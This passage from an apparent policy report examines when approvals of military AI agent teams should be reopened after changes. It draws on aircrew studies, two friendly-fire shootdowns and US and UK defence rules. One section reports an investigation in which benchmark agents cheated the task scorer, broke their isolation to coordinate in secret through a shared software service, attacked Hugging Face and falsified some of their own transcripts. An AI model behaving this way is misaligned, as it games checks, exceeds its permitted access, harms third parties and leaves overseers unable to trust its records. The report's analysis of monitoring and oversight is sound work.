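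### What happened in the simulators

Experiments can avoid some of the problems with accident records, because researchers can give familiar and unfamiliar crews the same flight. The best-known result of this kind comes from a NASA study of tiredness, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) put 20 volunteer airline crews through a simulated flight that included an unexpected mechanical fault. Half flew it within two or three hours of finishing a demanding three-day duty period, and the other half flew it after at least three days off duty.

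An expert observer rated the tired crews significantly higher than the rested ones on several aspects of performance relevant to safety, and the tired crews also communicated more. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers attributed this to most of the tired crews having just spent three days working together, while the rested crews usually had not worked together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the data, having flown together recently mattered far more than fatigue. The NTSB adds that crews familiar with each other made fewer serious errors.

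This supports the idea that a team needs time together, though less firmly than an experiment designed to test it would. The researchers assigned crews by duty schedule, so the familiar crews had also flown in the previous few hours, while the others had not flown for days. Recent practice might explain part of the difference. The sample was also small, with about ten crews in each group.

A later military experiment found almost the reverse. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, compared 17 US tanker crews in simulators. Some were fixed crews, whose members had flown together for a long time, and others were formed for a short period, as airline crews usually are. The fixed crews averaged 4.4 minor errors and the formed crews 2.6. The groups did not differ in major errors.

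Both results could be right. Two pilots may learn how each other communicates within a few days together, but after months they may skip checks because they expect each other to be correct. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and 17 crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect on major errors in either direction. But the tanker study counts against any general claim that an unchanged team is safer. It also suggests that a certificate could become less reliable even if the roster doesn't change.

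To apply this to AI teams, we need some idea of what familiarity would mean for an agent. Pilots get to know each other informally, by talking between flights and noticing what a colleague tends to forget. An agent with no memory between sessions can't build up this knowledge, so in that respect it would start every session as if the team were new. The practice notes that Shao and colleagues gave their orchestrators are a closer equivalent to the familiarity pilots develop.

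Unlike human experience, notes like these can be copied. A headquarters could let one copy of the planning team practise with its air-defence agent for a night and then give what it learned to every other copy, whereas two pilots have to spend the three days together themselves. But a supplier can replace the model behind the air-defence agent overnight, leaving the orchestrator to rely on notes that no longer describe how that agent behaves. Crew members rarely change that abruptly, so crew records may understate how quickly old experience can mislead an AI team.

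### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

Military accidents show in more detail how links between units fail. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, which protected the Kurdish population there. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs others, was controlling the fighters. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds", according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

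Several safeguards should have prevented this. The AWACS crew had been in radio contact with the helicopters and could have warned the fighters about them. Friendly aircraft also carried transponders, which answer an electronic challenge with a code. But the helicopters had stayed on the radio frequency and identification code meant for aircraft outside the no-fly zone, while the fighters used those meant for aircraft inside it. The fighter pilots could not hear the helicopters and did not get a reliable friendly reply to their electronic challenge. They made a visual pass, misidentified the helicopters and fired.

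The AWACS crew had a role much like the orchestrator's in the planning team. It was the only participant in contact with both sides, so it should have been able to see a contradiction that neither side could. It was also flying its first mission of that deployment. An advocate of the reopening rule could therefore cite the accident as a case where a new crew took over a coordinating role without a test of the whole arrangement.

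The radio and code mismatch complicates that reading because it predated the crew. Helicopters had flown in the zone on the wrong settings before, and previous AWACS crews had worked with them without a disaster. An exercise that included both helicopters and fighters might have exposed the problem when the new crew arrived, but it could also have done so a year earlier. The accident is good evidence for testing the assembled system at least once under realistic conditions, but weaker evidence that the change of crew made a test necessary.

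The mismatch also shows that the arrangement in use can differ from the one on paper. A certifier reading the operation's plans would have found a sensible scheme of frequencies and codes. But the helicopter crews had never followed the part of the scheme that mattered, so nobody had announced a change in structure.

The congressional audit office, GAO, later reviewed the Air Force's investigation. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) judged that the investigation was extensive and handled evidence properly, and that its report, with a few exceptions, gave an overview of the facts. The Air Force's report focused on command and control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony to Congress, also found that the investigation had met its objective. The basic facts are therefore fairly secure, but a sound account of one accident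 can't establish how much each cause contributed.

Some causes had little to do with the team. The pilots misidentified the helicopters by eye, and better training in recognising aircraft might have saved everyone aboard, even with the wrong codes and no warning from the AWACS. A test of the pilots alone could have checked this individual skill.

### The Tornado shootdown of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery uses radar and computers to classify incoming objects, and its human crew decides whether to fire. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Ministry of Defence's summary of the official British inquiry, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on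 radar.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The British board of inquiry thought that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. This is the clearest example of a structure change in either accident, because the battery lacked a link but an inventory of its crew, launchers and radar would have shown nothing wrong.

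It was one of several contributing factors. Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 55403* lists eight from the board's findings, including the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's autonomous operation and the state of the Tornado's transponder. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent towards its base happened to fit these criteria. The board thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to possess.

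The table sorts the main factors in the two accidents by their connection to a change in the team.

| Accident | Factor | Connection to a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | AWACS crew on its first mission of the deployment | Change of members |
| 1994 | Helicopters on the wrong frequency and code | Practice differed from the plan, but had done so for some time |
| 1994 | Pilots' visual misidentification | None |
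| 2003 | Battery without its communications equipment | Missing link |
| 2003 | Tornado's transponder not working | Faulty component, which also cut a link |
| 2003 | Broad criteria for classifying missiles | None |
| 2003 | Rules of engagement and training | None |

A rule like the one Richard and colleagues propose would have applied to the battery if its approval had assumed a full connection to battalion headquarters. But reopening that approval would have helped only if testers had thought to simulate the dangerous case, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder on a steep descent. A drill against simulated Iraqi missiles would have gone well. The criteria would have been too broad even in a fully connected battery, which could therefore have passed its original certification with the same flaw.

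The commander would still have had to decide what to do about the missing link. Iraqi missiles were a real threat in the first days of the invasion, so standing the battery down until its equipment arrived might have led to deaths on the ground. A more modest response would have been to restrict when the crew could fire in self-defence, or to keep returning aircraft away from the battery. The Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, draws a similar lesson, that commanders should keep reviewing the rules of engagement and match each weapon's permission to fire to the situation, including how much of the air picture its crew can see.

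American and British investigators stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin also mentioned the transponder but told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). An analyst looking for structure changes could easily stress the missing communications instead. The facts would support all three accounts, which is one reason not to use such accidents to estimate how often changes cause failures.

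Hindsight makes the difficulty worse, because an old radio habit looks like an obvious warning once investigators know that a fighter shot down a friendly helicopter. They have no comparable reason to examine the many days when a new AWACS crew took over, or a battery worked with poor communications, and nothing happened. Both inquiries can show how a broken link or an unfamiliar team contributes to a disaster, but measuring the added risk also requires records of uneventful days. The NTSB recognised this when it asked airlines for their crew schedules.

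### The team that nobody declared

In the crew records and both shootdowns, someone could have known that the team had changed. An airline keeps a schedule of who flies with whom, and the Patriot battery's superiors knew that its equipment was missing. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, no one could have known that the team had changed. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the incident at the company's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

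OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat. While looking, some noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software. One agent began leaving messages there on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages.

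By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of a joint effort to deceive the program that scored their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying to understand how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers.

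The group soon developed a structure. About ten hours after the board began, a newly arrived agent found it and started assigning work to others, who often passed parts of it on. This agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The agents also adopted conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing a piece of work.

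In the terms used for the planning team, one agent had become an orchestrator and many others had become its subagents. OpenAI had not appointed the orchestrator, and no configuration file recorded the relationship, so the team had formed without a declared change. Strictly applied, the proposed rule would not have reopened assurance, because OpenAI had launched thousands of separate agents, each of which remained as launched, and there was no approved team whose roster or structure could have changed.

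Their combined abilities did change. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to inform the rest. Testing an agent alone would probably not have revealed this behaviour, since an agent with nobody to inform has no reason to take that risk. It might well have revealed the inclination to cheat, which many agents showed before they found the board. The impossible tasks and the poorly isolated software service were also ordinary faults that engineers could have found without studying teamwork.

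The numbers are estimates. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say the text marks any removals that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. None of this casts much doubt on the central finding, because the rule doesn't depend on whether 1,100 or 1,300 agents took part.

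One incident can't show how often agents form such groups. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched used the board, and most of the early arrivals had an unusual reason to look for help. A planning team with achievable tasks and well-guarded connections might never do anything similar. But nobody would hear about a group of agents that found a shared channel and used it harmlessly, so the public record probably undercounts undeclared teams and overstates how destructive they are.

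A military version could be much less dramatic. Suppose a headquarters has separately certified a planning team and a convoy-scheduling team, and both save working files in the same folder. The planning team's supply agent finds the convoy team's forecasts there and starts using them, and later the convoy team starts reading the supply agent's plans. Neither roster has changed, and both configuration records are still accurate, but the two teams now influence each other in ways that neither certificate covered. Someone would have to notice this before the headquarters could reopen the assurance of either team, for instance by monitoring which files each agent reads.

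Such monitoring cannot depend entirely on what the agents record about themselves. OpenAI's agents studied how to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A log written by a separate system that the agents cannot access would be better evidence of who communicated with whom.

If copies of the planning team attempt test problems side by side and can read one another's files, one copy's good solution could spread to the rest, and 299 clean runs would no longer be independent. In the OpenAI incident, agents began to cooperate during a test, although OpenAI had also assumed that they could not communicate. Testers should therefore try to pass a message between runs before they rely on the results.

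## What defence rules require after a change

A headquarters that adds an air-defence subagent to its planning team does so deliberately, whereas OpenAI's agents formed a team without anyone deciding that they should. Several existing defence rules might apply to the headquarters' decision. Some are binding, so an official who ignores them breaks an order or a law. Others are guidance that a programme can set aside.

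No published American or British rule appears to make an approval lapse just because a team has gained an agent. The closest rules apply to weapons, and a planning team may not count as a weapon. Classified practice could be stricter or looser than the published rules.

### When a modified weapon needs new approval

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a version issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator.

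Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

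Suppose a group of armed drones carries a team of agents that together choose which enemy vehicles to strike. Adding a subagent that recognises air-defence radars would give the drones a new kind of target, which an approval limited to vehicles would not cover. Adding a subagent that only shortens the routes between search areas would also change the algorithms, but the drones' owner could reasonably argue that the difference is not substantial.

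The answer depends heavily on how officials worded the original approval. If they had approved strikes on "military vehicles and radars", the approval might cover even the radar subagent. A service that expects to change its agents often therefore has a reason to request a broad approval at the start, which gives the three officials reason to ask what evidence supports the broader scope.

The triggers include changes to algorithms but not to a team's members or connections. A structural change, such as letting two agents communicate directly, would count only if officials treat the team's coordination logic as one of the "system algorithms". That reading is natural, since an orchestrator's rules for dividing work are an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But the Department of Defense defines neither "algorithm" nor "substantially", so two services could treat the same change differently.

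The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgement about whether it needs a review. Under the directive, a working group of policy, testing and legal staff advises on this point only if the service asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the lack of clarity about who determines when a review is necessary. This lack of clarity matters more for agent teams, whose owners might face the question every week, than for missiles, which undergo a few large modifications over many years.

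To give a second approval before fielding, the three officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also check that the legal review is complete, that operators are adequately trained, and that a monitoring regime can detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. These requirements apply to the weapon as a system, so certifying the radar subagent alone would not meet them.

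In urgent cases, any of the four officials named above can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the review and its criteria but does not mention the directive's separate section on testing. A waiver could therefore remove the requirement for three senior approvals, but the service would still have to test what it had changed.

The public record contains almost no decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the threshold. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive. When asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Officials may have settled many borderline cases privately, but a programme manager outside those discussions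 can't use them as precedents.

The reviews are also poorly timed for agent teams. Formal development begins at a fixed acquisition milestone for a major programme, and after a preliminary design review for others. An application that a specialist writes within 24 hours, as at Transportation Command, may never have a preliminary design review. The review before fielding is harder to avoid, because the Department of Defense counts prototypes as fielded once they are in operational use.

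### Retesting after smaller changes

The directive sets a much lower threshold for retesting a changed weapon than for approving it again. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation directs this work. The route-planning subagent would therefore need some retesting even if it did not need a new senior approval.

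The amount of retesting required depends on the weapon's operating states, which describe its status at a given moment. A drone's states might include searching, tracking, waiting for permission and attacking. Testers must identify any new states that a change creates. If the director orders it, they must then test each new or revised state enough to characterise the weapon's behaviour in that state.

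A weapon also has a state transition matrix, which records the states it can move between. The drone might be able to go from tracking to waiting for permission, but not directly to attacking. The Department of Defense warns that a change that alters this matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E", meaning a new operational test and evaluation of the entire weapon.

This provision is probably the closest existing counterpart to the rule that Richard and colleagues propose. Under it, a local change can require a test of the whole weapon, and the focus is on behaviour rather than the list of parts. It could also apply to some structural changes that leave every agent in place, for example if engineers let a targeting agent pass a target to the firing agent without the usual confirmation.

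The directive is also more selective than the proposed rule. A subagent that affects no safety feature and creates no new state might need only a brief check, much as a tank crew can replace its loader without qualifying again. The directive lets the testing director decide whether to order a whole-system test.

Someone has to list the states, which is difficult for an agent team. Engineers can list them for a drone that follows a fixed program, but a planning team's state includes its accumulated memory and every message the agents have exchanged. A short list such as "idle", "planning" and "waiting for approval" would stay the same after the air-defence agent joined, even if the plans became much worse. A list detailed enough to capture the memory would change with almost every message and trigger tests continually.

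Two other provisions depend less on such a list. Testing has to include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and services have to monitor their weapons for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. This monitoring could detect an agent team whose behaviour had drifted without a declared change. However, the directive sets no threshold for drift, and Richard and colleagues' companion trigger based on measured interaction has the same gap.

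The Department of Defense also wants weapons to be easy to change. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI-enabled weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and the officials who approve fielding must see that the reprogramming can be done fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Requiring a complete retest before every correction would work against that aim. A supplier might hesitate to repair a dangerous subagent if doing so would take the whole weapon out of service for a month.

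### Why a planning team may fall outside

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The planning team produces courses of action for a commander and cannot fire weapons, so its owner could say that none of the directive's requirements apply. The directive's exclusion of cyberspace capabilities would also cover much of Army Cyber Command's work with agents, however many agent roles the command adds.

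One could argue for including the planning team. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system covers weapons that use autonomy to identify targets, cue them to operators, prioritise selected targets or time an attack, provided that an operator still chooses what to engage. A strike agent that ranks targets does some of this. If the headquarters connected it closely to particular weapons, officials might treat the agent and the weapons as a single system.

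Even if the planning team formed part of a semi-autonomous weapon, adding the air-defence agent would not require the three senior approvals, because purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. But the team would have to test any change made after its initial operational test, a duty the directive does not impose on planning teams outside its scope.

A change in permissions could matter more than a new agent. If the headquarters let the orchestrator send strike orders directly to armed drones, without an operator choosing the targets, the combined system would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing such a modification without specific approval. The change would therefore call for the full senior review, even though the team had the same agents as before.

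It is disputed whether the Pentagon is moving in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. The revised text describes future systems in which AI will initiate actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. By the official's account, the teams now in use, including those in Agent Network, are decision aids.

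*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this approach leaves out the most important layer, the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. It reasons that the directive's definition depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, and that such software can select and engage targets. In practice, officials still apply the category mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force. CSIS therefore proposes that the definition cover any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

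That wording would still leave out the planning team as long as a commander chooses the targets. Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS proposes covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much broader scope could include the supply agent, since an incorrect fuel estimate can get soldiers killed. It would close the gap for planning teams, but it would also send many ordinary staff tools through a review that Pentagon officials designed for weapons.

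### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump has ordered a revision of the directive, which is an opportunity to settle the question of scope. His national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The update has to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September.

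On 24 July, Tan (2026) was still calling for updated definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It might have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Anyone applying the 2023 text to a new case should first confirm that it is still in force.

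Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarises the four aims of NSPM-11 as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies have to remove barriers to adoption, but they also have to test their AI for security and reliability and ensure that no company can materially modify it. The last requirement matters for an agent team whose supplier can update the underlying model overnight. A contract that prevented such updates would stop one kind of undeclared change, but it would not govern what the headquarters itself adds.

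In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, specify testing criteria and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The repository could eventually provide records of how often systems fail after a change, the most obvious gap in the evidence on this subject, provided that units also record their systems' configurations.

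The House version defers more to the Pentagon, but one of its provisions closely describes the planning team. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language requiring guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including systems for operational planning. If the provision became law, the owner of a planning team could no longer assume that the team was exempt from all such rules because it only gives advice. However, the provision would require the Pentagon only to write or revise guidelines, and those guidelines would not have to withdraw approval when an agent joins the team.

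### Testing manuals and security authorizations

Other American documents apply to decision aids as well as weapons. In 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework on systems integration. It belongs to a set that separately addresses testing an AI model, integrating it into a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operations. A programme that followed this sequence after adding the air-defence agent would test the agent and then test it again inside the team. The frameworks are guidance, so skipping the second test would be poor practice but would not end the team's approval.

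The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect in December 2024 and carries more authority. It mainly covers programmes that the testing director oversees, which may never include a planning tool that a command builds for itself. Where the manual applies, it governs how testers plan and carry out their work, but someone else decides whether to keep using a changed team.

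Cybersecurity rules come closest to reopening an approval when an ordinary software system changes. An authorizing official must accept the system's security risk before permitting it to operate, and may have to decide again after a significant change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose risk framework the Pentagon adapted, defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. Its examples include installing a new application, changing ports or protocols, and altering how the system processes information.

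Adding the air-defence agent could easily qualify. It might be a new application that connects to an intelligence database and sends data to the orchestrator by a new route. The authorizing official would want the affected security controls reassessed, and could grant a limited authorization while engineers corrected any weaknesses. Staff would not normally have to reassess every unaffected control.

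The result would depend on how engineers built the agent. If they gave new instructions to a model already running on the network, with access to the same data, the security risk might hardly change, but the orchestrator could still start dividing the campaign objective badly. A harmless agent that only formats reports, however, might open a new network port and require a full security decision. Because the trigger is based on security risk, it can miss changes that make plans worse and catch changes that don't affect them.

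These rules are also changing. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to its risk framework that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Stanley's review of the 18-month authorization process is another attempt to save time. Continuous monitoring suits a frequently changing team much better than an approval every few years, but a program that monitors for intrusions won't detect that the supply and strike agents have recorded different locations for the same brigade.

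MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon software instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires developers to document the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A human must also review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. If a specialist used an AI coding tool to write the air-defence agent, the instruction might require someone to approve the agent's code. That review would provide evidence about the new component, but the reviewer would not have to run the assembled team.

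### British policy and the system card

The British Ministry of Defence governs AI through JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI whose first part appeared in November 2024. It is binding policy within the ministry but not legislation. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers defence AI in general, not only autonomous weapons, so a British headquarters would have to follow it even if its AI planning team only gave advice.

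Under JSP 936, named senior officers are responsible for AI risk, and teams are expected to manage that risk throughout a system's life. An officer responsible for the planning team would have good reason to reassess it after adding a subagent. But the policy does not appear to specify that adding an agent cancels an approval. The officer would decide how much new evidence to collect, so a careful officer might order a full exercise while another accepted only a test of the new agent.

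The ministry's test and evaluation strategy, published in January 2026, sets priorities for the people and facilities that carry out tests. It does not decide whether a particular system may operate, but it could indirectly affect whether a changed team is retested. A headquarters is much more likely to retest if a suitable test range and trained evaluators are available when the team changes.

In 2025, Knack and colleagues recommended a system card, which would make changes easier to see than a model card, because a model card describes only one AI model. For the planning team, the system card could record the orchestrator, the three subagents, their connections, the data they can reach and the tests the team has passed. After the air-defence agent joined, a reader could compare the card with the team in use and see that the test results came from an earlier version of the team.

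A card alone would only record the team's configuration. The headquarters could add a fourth agent's name to it while the test results remained out of date. For such an update to affect the approval, a binding rule would have to tie the approval to the configuration listed on the card. The card would also need to include instructions and memory, because a change to either can alter the team's behaviour even if the list of agents stays the same.

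### Legal review of a modified weapon

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its policies require legal reviews of weapons.

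The article refers to new weapons and does not mention modifications. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross also includes existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after an earlier legal review. The guide is influential but not binding. States conduct their own reviews and rarely publish them, so it is unclear how small a software change they would consider worth reviewing.

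American policy is more explicit for the weapons it covers. The Department of Defense requires legal reviews of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This requirement does not repeat the condition that a modification be substantial. The armed drones' route-planning subagent might therefore need legal review even if it never went to the three senior officials. The review could be short if the change did not affect targets or the harm an attack would cause.

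A legal review serves a different purpose from an assurance case. In a legal review, lawyers assess whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, for instance by directing it at military targets and not at civilians. An added subagent that made the drones confuse ambulances with military trucks would raise a legal issue, while one that only made plans slow and wasteful would not. To find out how often the drones confuse the vehicles, the lawyers would need test results from the complete weapon.

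The planning team is a difficult case because it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but the treaty also covers means and methods of warfare. Officials could argue that the team only helps commanders apply methods that lawyers have already reviewed. Others could reply that a team generating hundreds of strike options a day may change how a force fights. Even on that view, the headquarters would need a reason to think that adding one air-defence agent had changed the method, and most such additions probably would not change it.

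### Pressure to field changes faster

American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. The artificial intelligence strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. On that schedule, the models in a planning team could change several times a year, and Emde and colleagues' experiments suggest that changing a model can matter a great deal.

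One officer could not score all the plans in the example retest described earlier within 30 days, but four could finish in about a week and a half. A whole-team retest could therefore meet the target only if the headquarters can repeatedly spare experienced staff, perhaps during a war.

A memorandum on defences against drones shows how the Pentagon might handle repeated approvals more generally. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service that has already reviewed a counter-drone system's weapons safety cannot review the same configuration and use again unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues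 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, whose wording is the one to follow.

The memorandum places the burden of proof on whoever wants another safety review, who must identify a material change and a new risk. The rule proposed by Richard and colleagues instead places it on whoever wants to avoid reassessment, who must show that the old evidence still applies. Both would lead to a reassessment when a change is obviously dangerous, but only the proposed rule would require one for a new agent whose effects nobody yet understands.

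They might conflict less than it seems, because the memorandum protects a system from another review only while its configuration stays the same. Adding an agent arguably creates a new configuration, which would leave the service free to review the system again. The memorandum also covers only counter-drone systems, so it does not apply to the planning team. It matters here because it indicates what the Pentagon's leadership considers an unnecessary delay.

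Some of its methods would also be useful for agent teams. Approvers have to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A headquarters could similarly let the enlarged planning team work on a few low-risk problems for two weeks while testers finished their evaluation. This would fill a gap in Richard and colleagues' proposal, which does not specify whether a team must stop work while its assurance is open.

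The memorandum's approach to existing evidence is less suitable for agent teams. ExecutiveGov reports that when another part of the government has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, approvers must use that documentation to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. This makes sense when the Army buys a radar that the Navy has already tested in the same setup. But approvers who applied the rule carelessly to agent teams could accept separate clearances for four agents as evidence about a team that nobody had tested.

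The memorandum also makes refusal harder than approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if no decision comes within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The argument for these rules is serious, since a base without working defences may lose people to drones while officials wait for paperwork. But an official who must justify refusals but not approvals will probably approve more doubtful cases, including some changes that needed a closer look.

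In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate bill, however, would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. The director would also have to decide which changed weapons need a new whole-system test. A smaller office may order fewer of these tests even if the directive's wording stays the same.

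Some of the work could move to new organisations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a command for drones and other uncrewed systems to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for an acquisition process that brings operators and developers together and emphasises rapid testing. The Senate bill would give authority over operational tests to a similar command. Testers working beside the users could reassess a changed AI team within days, but their commander would also be under pressure to field it.

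Congress is encouraging this pace as well as adding safeguards. The same Senate bill directs the Pentagon to prepare for agentic AI "at scale and speed", Breaking Defense (2026) reports. It also reports that the House Armed Services Committee has a provision titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". As of October, these bills had not become law.

### One added subagent under each rule

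The table applies each rule to the air-defence agent, or to a similar agent on the armed drones if the rule covers only weapons.

| Rule and status | Would the addition reopen approval? | Who decides | Evidence required | Waiver or faster route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review; binding, revision overdue | Planning team: no. Drones: only if the change is substantial and outside the approved scope | Three senior officials, after the service submits the weapon | Realistic testing, monitoring plan, operator training and legal review | Deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need |
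| Directive 3000.09, retesting; binding, revision overdue | Planning team: probably not covered. Drones: tests required, but approval does not lapse | The service and the testing director | Checks on safety features, tests of new operating states, possibly a whole-system test | None specified |
| Manual 5000.101; binding within its scope | No automatic lapse | Testing officials, with a separate fielding authority | Operational testing | Depends on the programme |
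| Systems-integration framework; guidance | No | The programme | Tests of the agent inside the team | Programme can depart from it |
| Cybersecurity authorization; binding | Yes, if the change is likely to affect security substantively | Authorizing official | Reassessment of affected security controls | Authorization with conditions |
| Counter-drone memorandum; binding for those systems only | Planning team: not covered. Counter-drone weapon: new safety review if a material change creates a new risk | Approval authority in each service | Earlier approvals and tests, plus evidence about the new risk | Interim, conditional or time-limited approval |
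| JSP 936; binding policy within the UK ministry | Not automatically | Responsible senior officer | Enough to manage the changed risk | No exception specific to added agents |
| System card; recommendation | No, but the card would need updating | Nobody, unless a binding rule adopts it | Record of the new configuration and its tests | Not applicable |
| Article 36; binding on parties, including the UK but not the US | Planning team: probably not. Drones: a new legal review if the change could affect lawful use | The state concerned | Legal analysis, supported by tests of the weapon | None in the treaty |

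## How other regulated fields handle change

Under most of these defence rules, an official must judge whether the air-defence agent changes the planning team enough to matter. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, cloud services and nuclear plants have faced the same question for longer. They approve some changes in advance, sort changes by significance, review whole systems at intervals, or divide a certificate into modules. Each method depends on conditions that a team of agents may not meet.

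### Approving changes in advance

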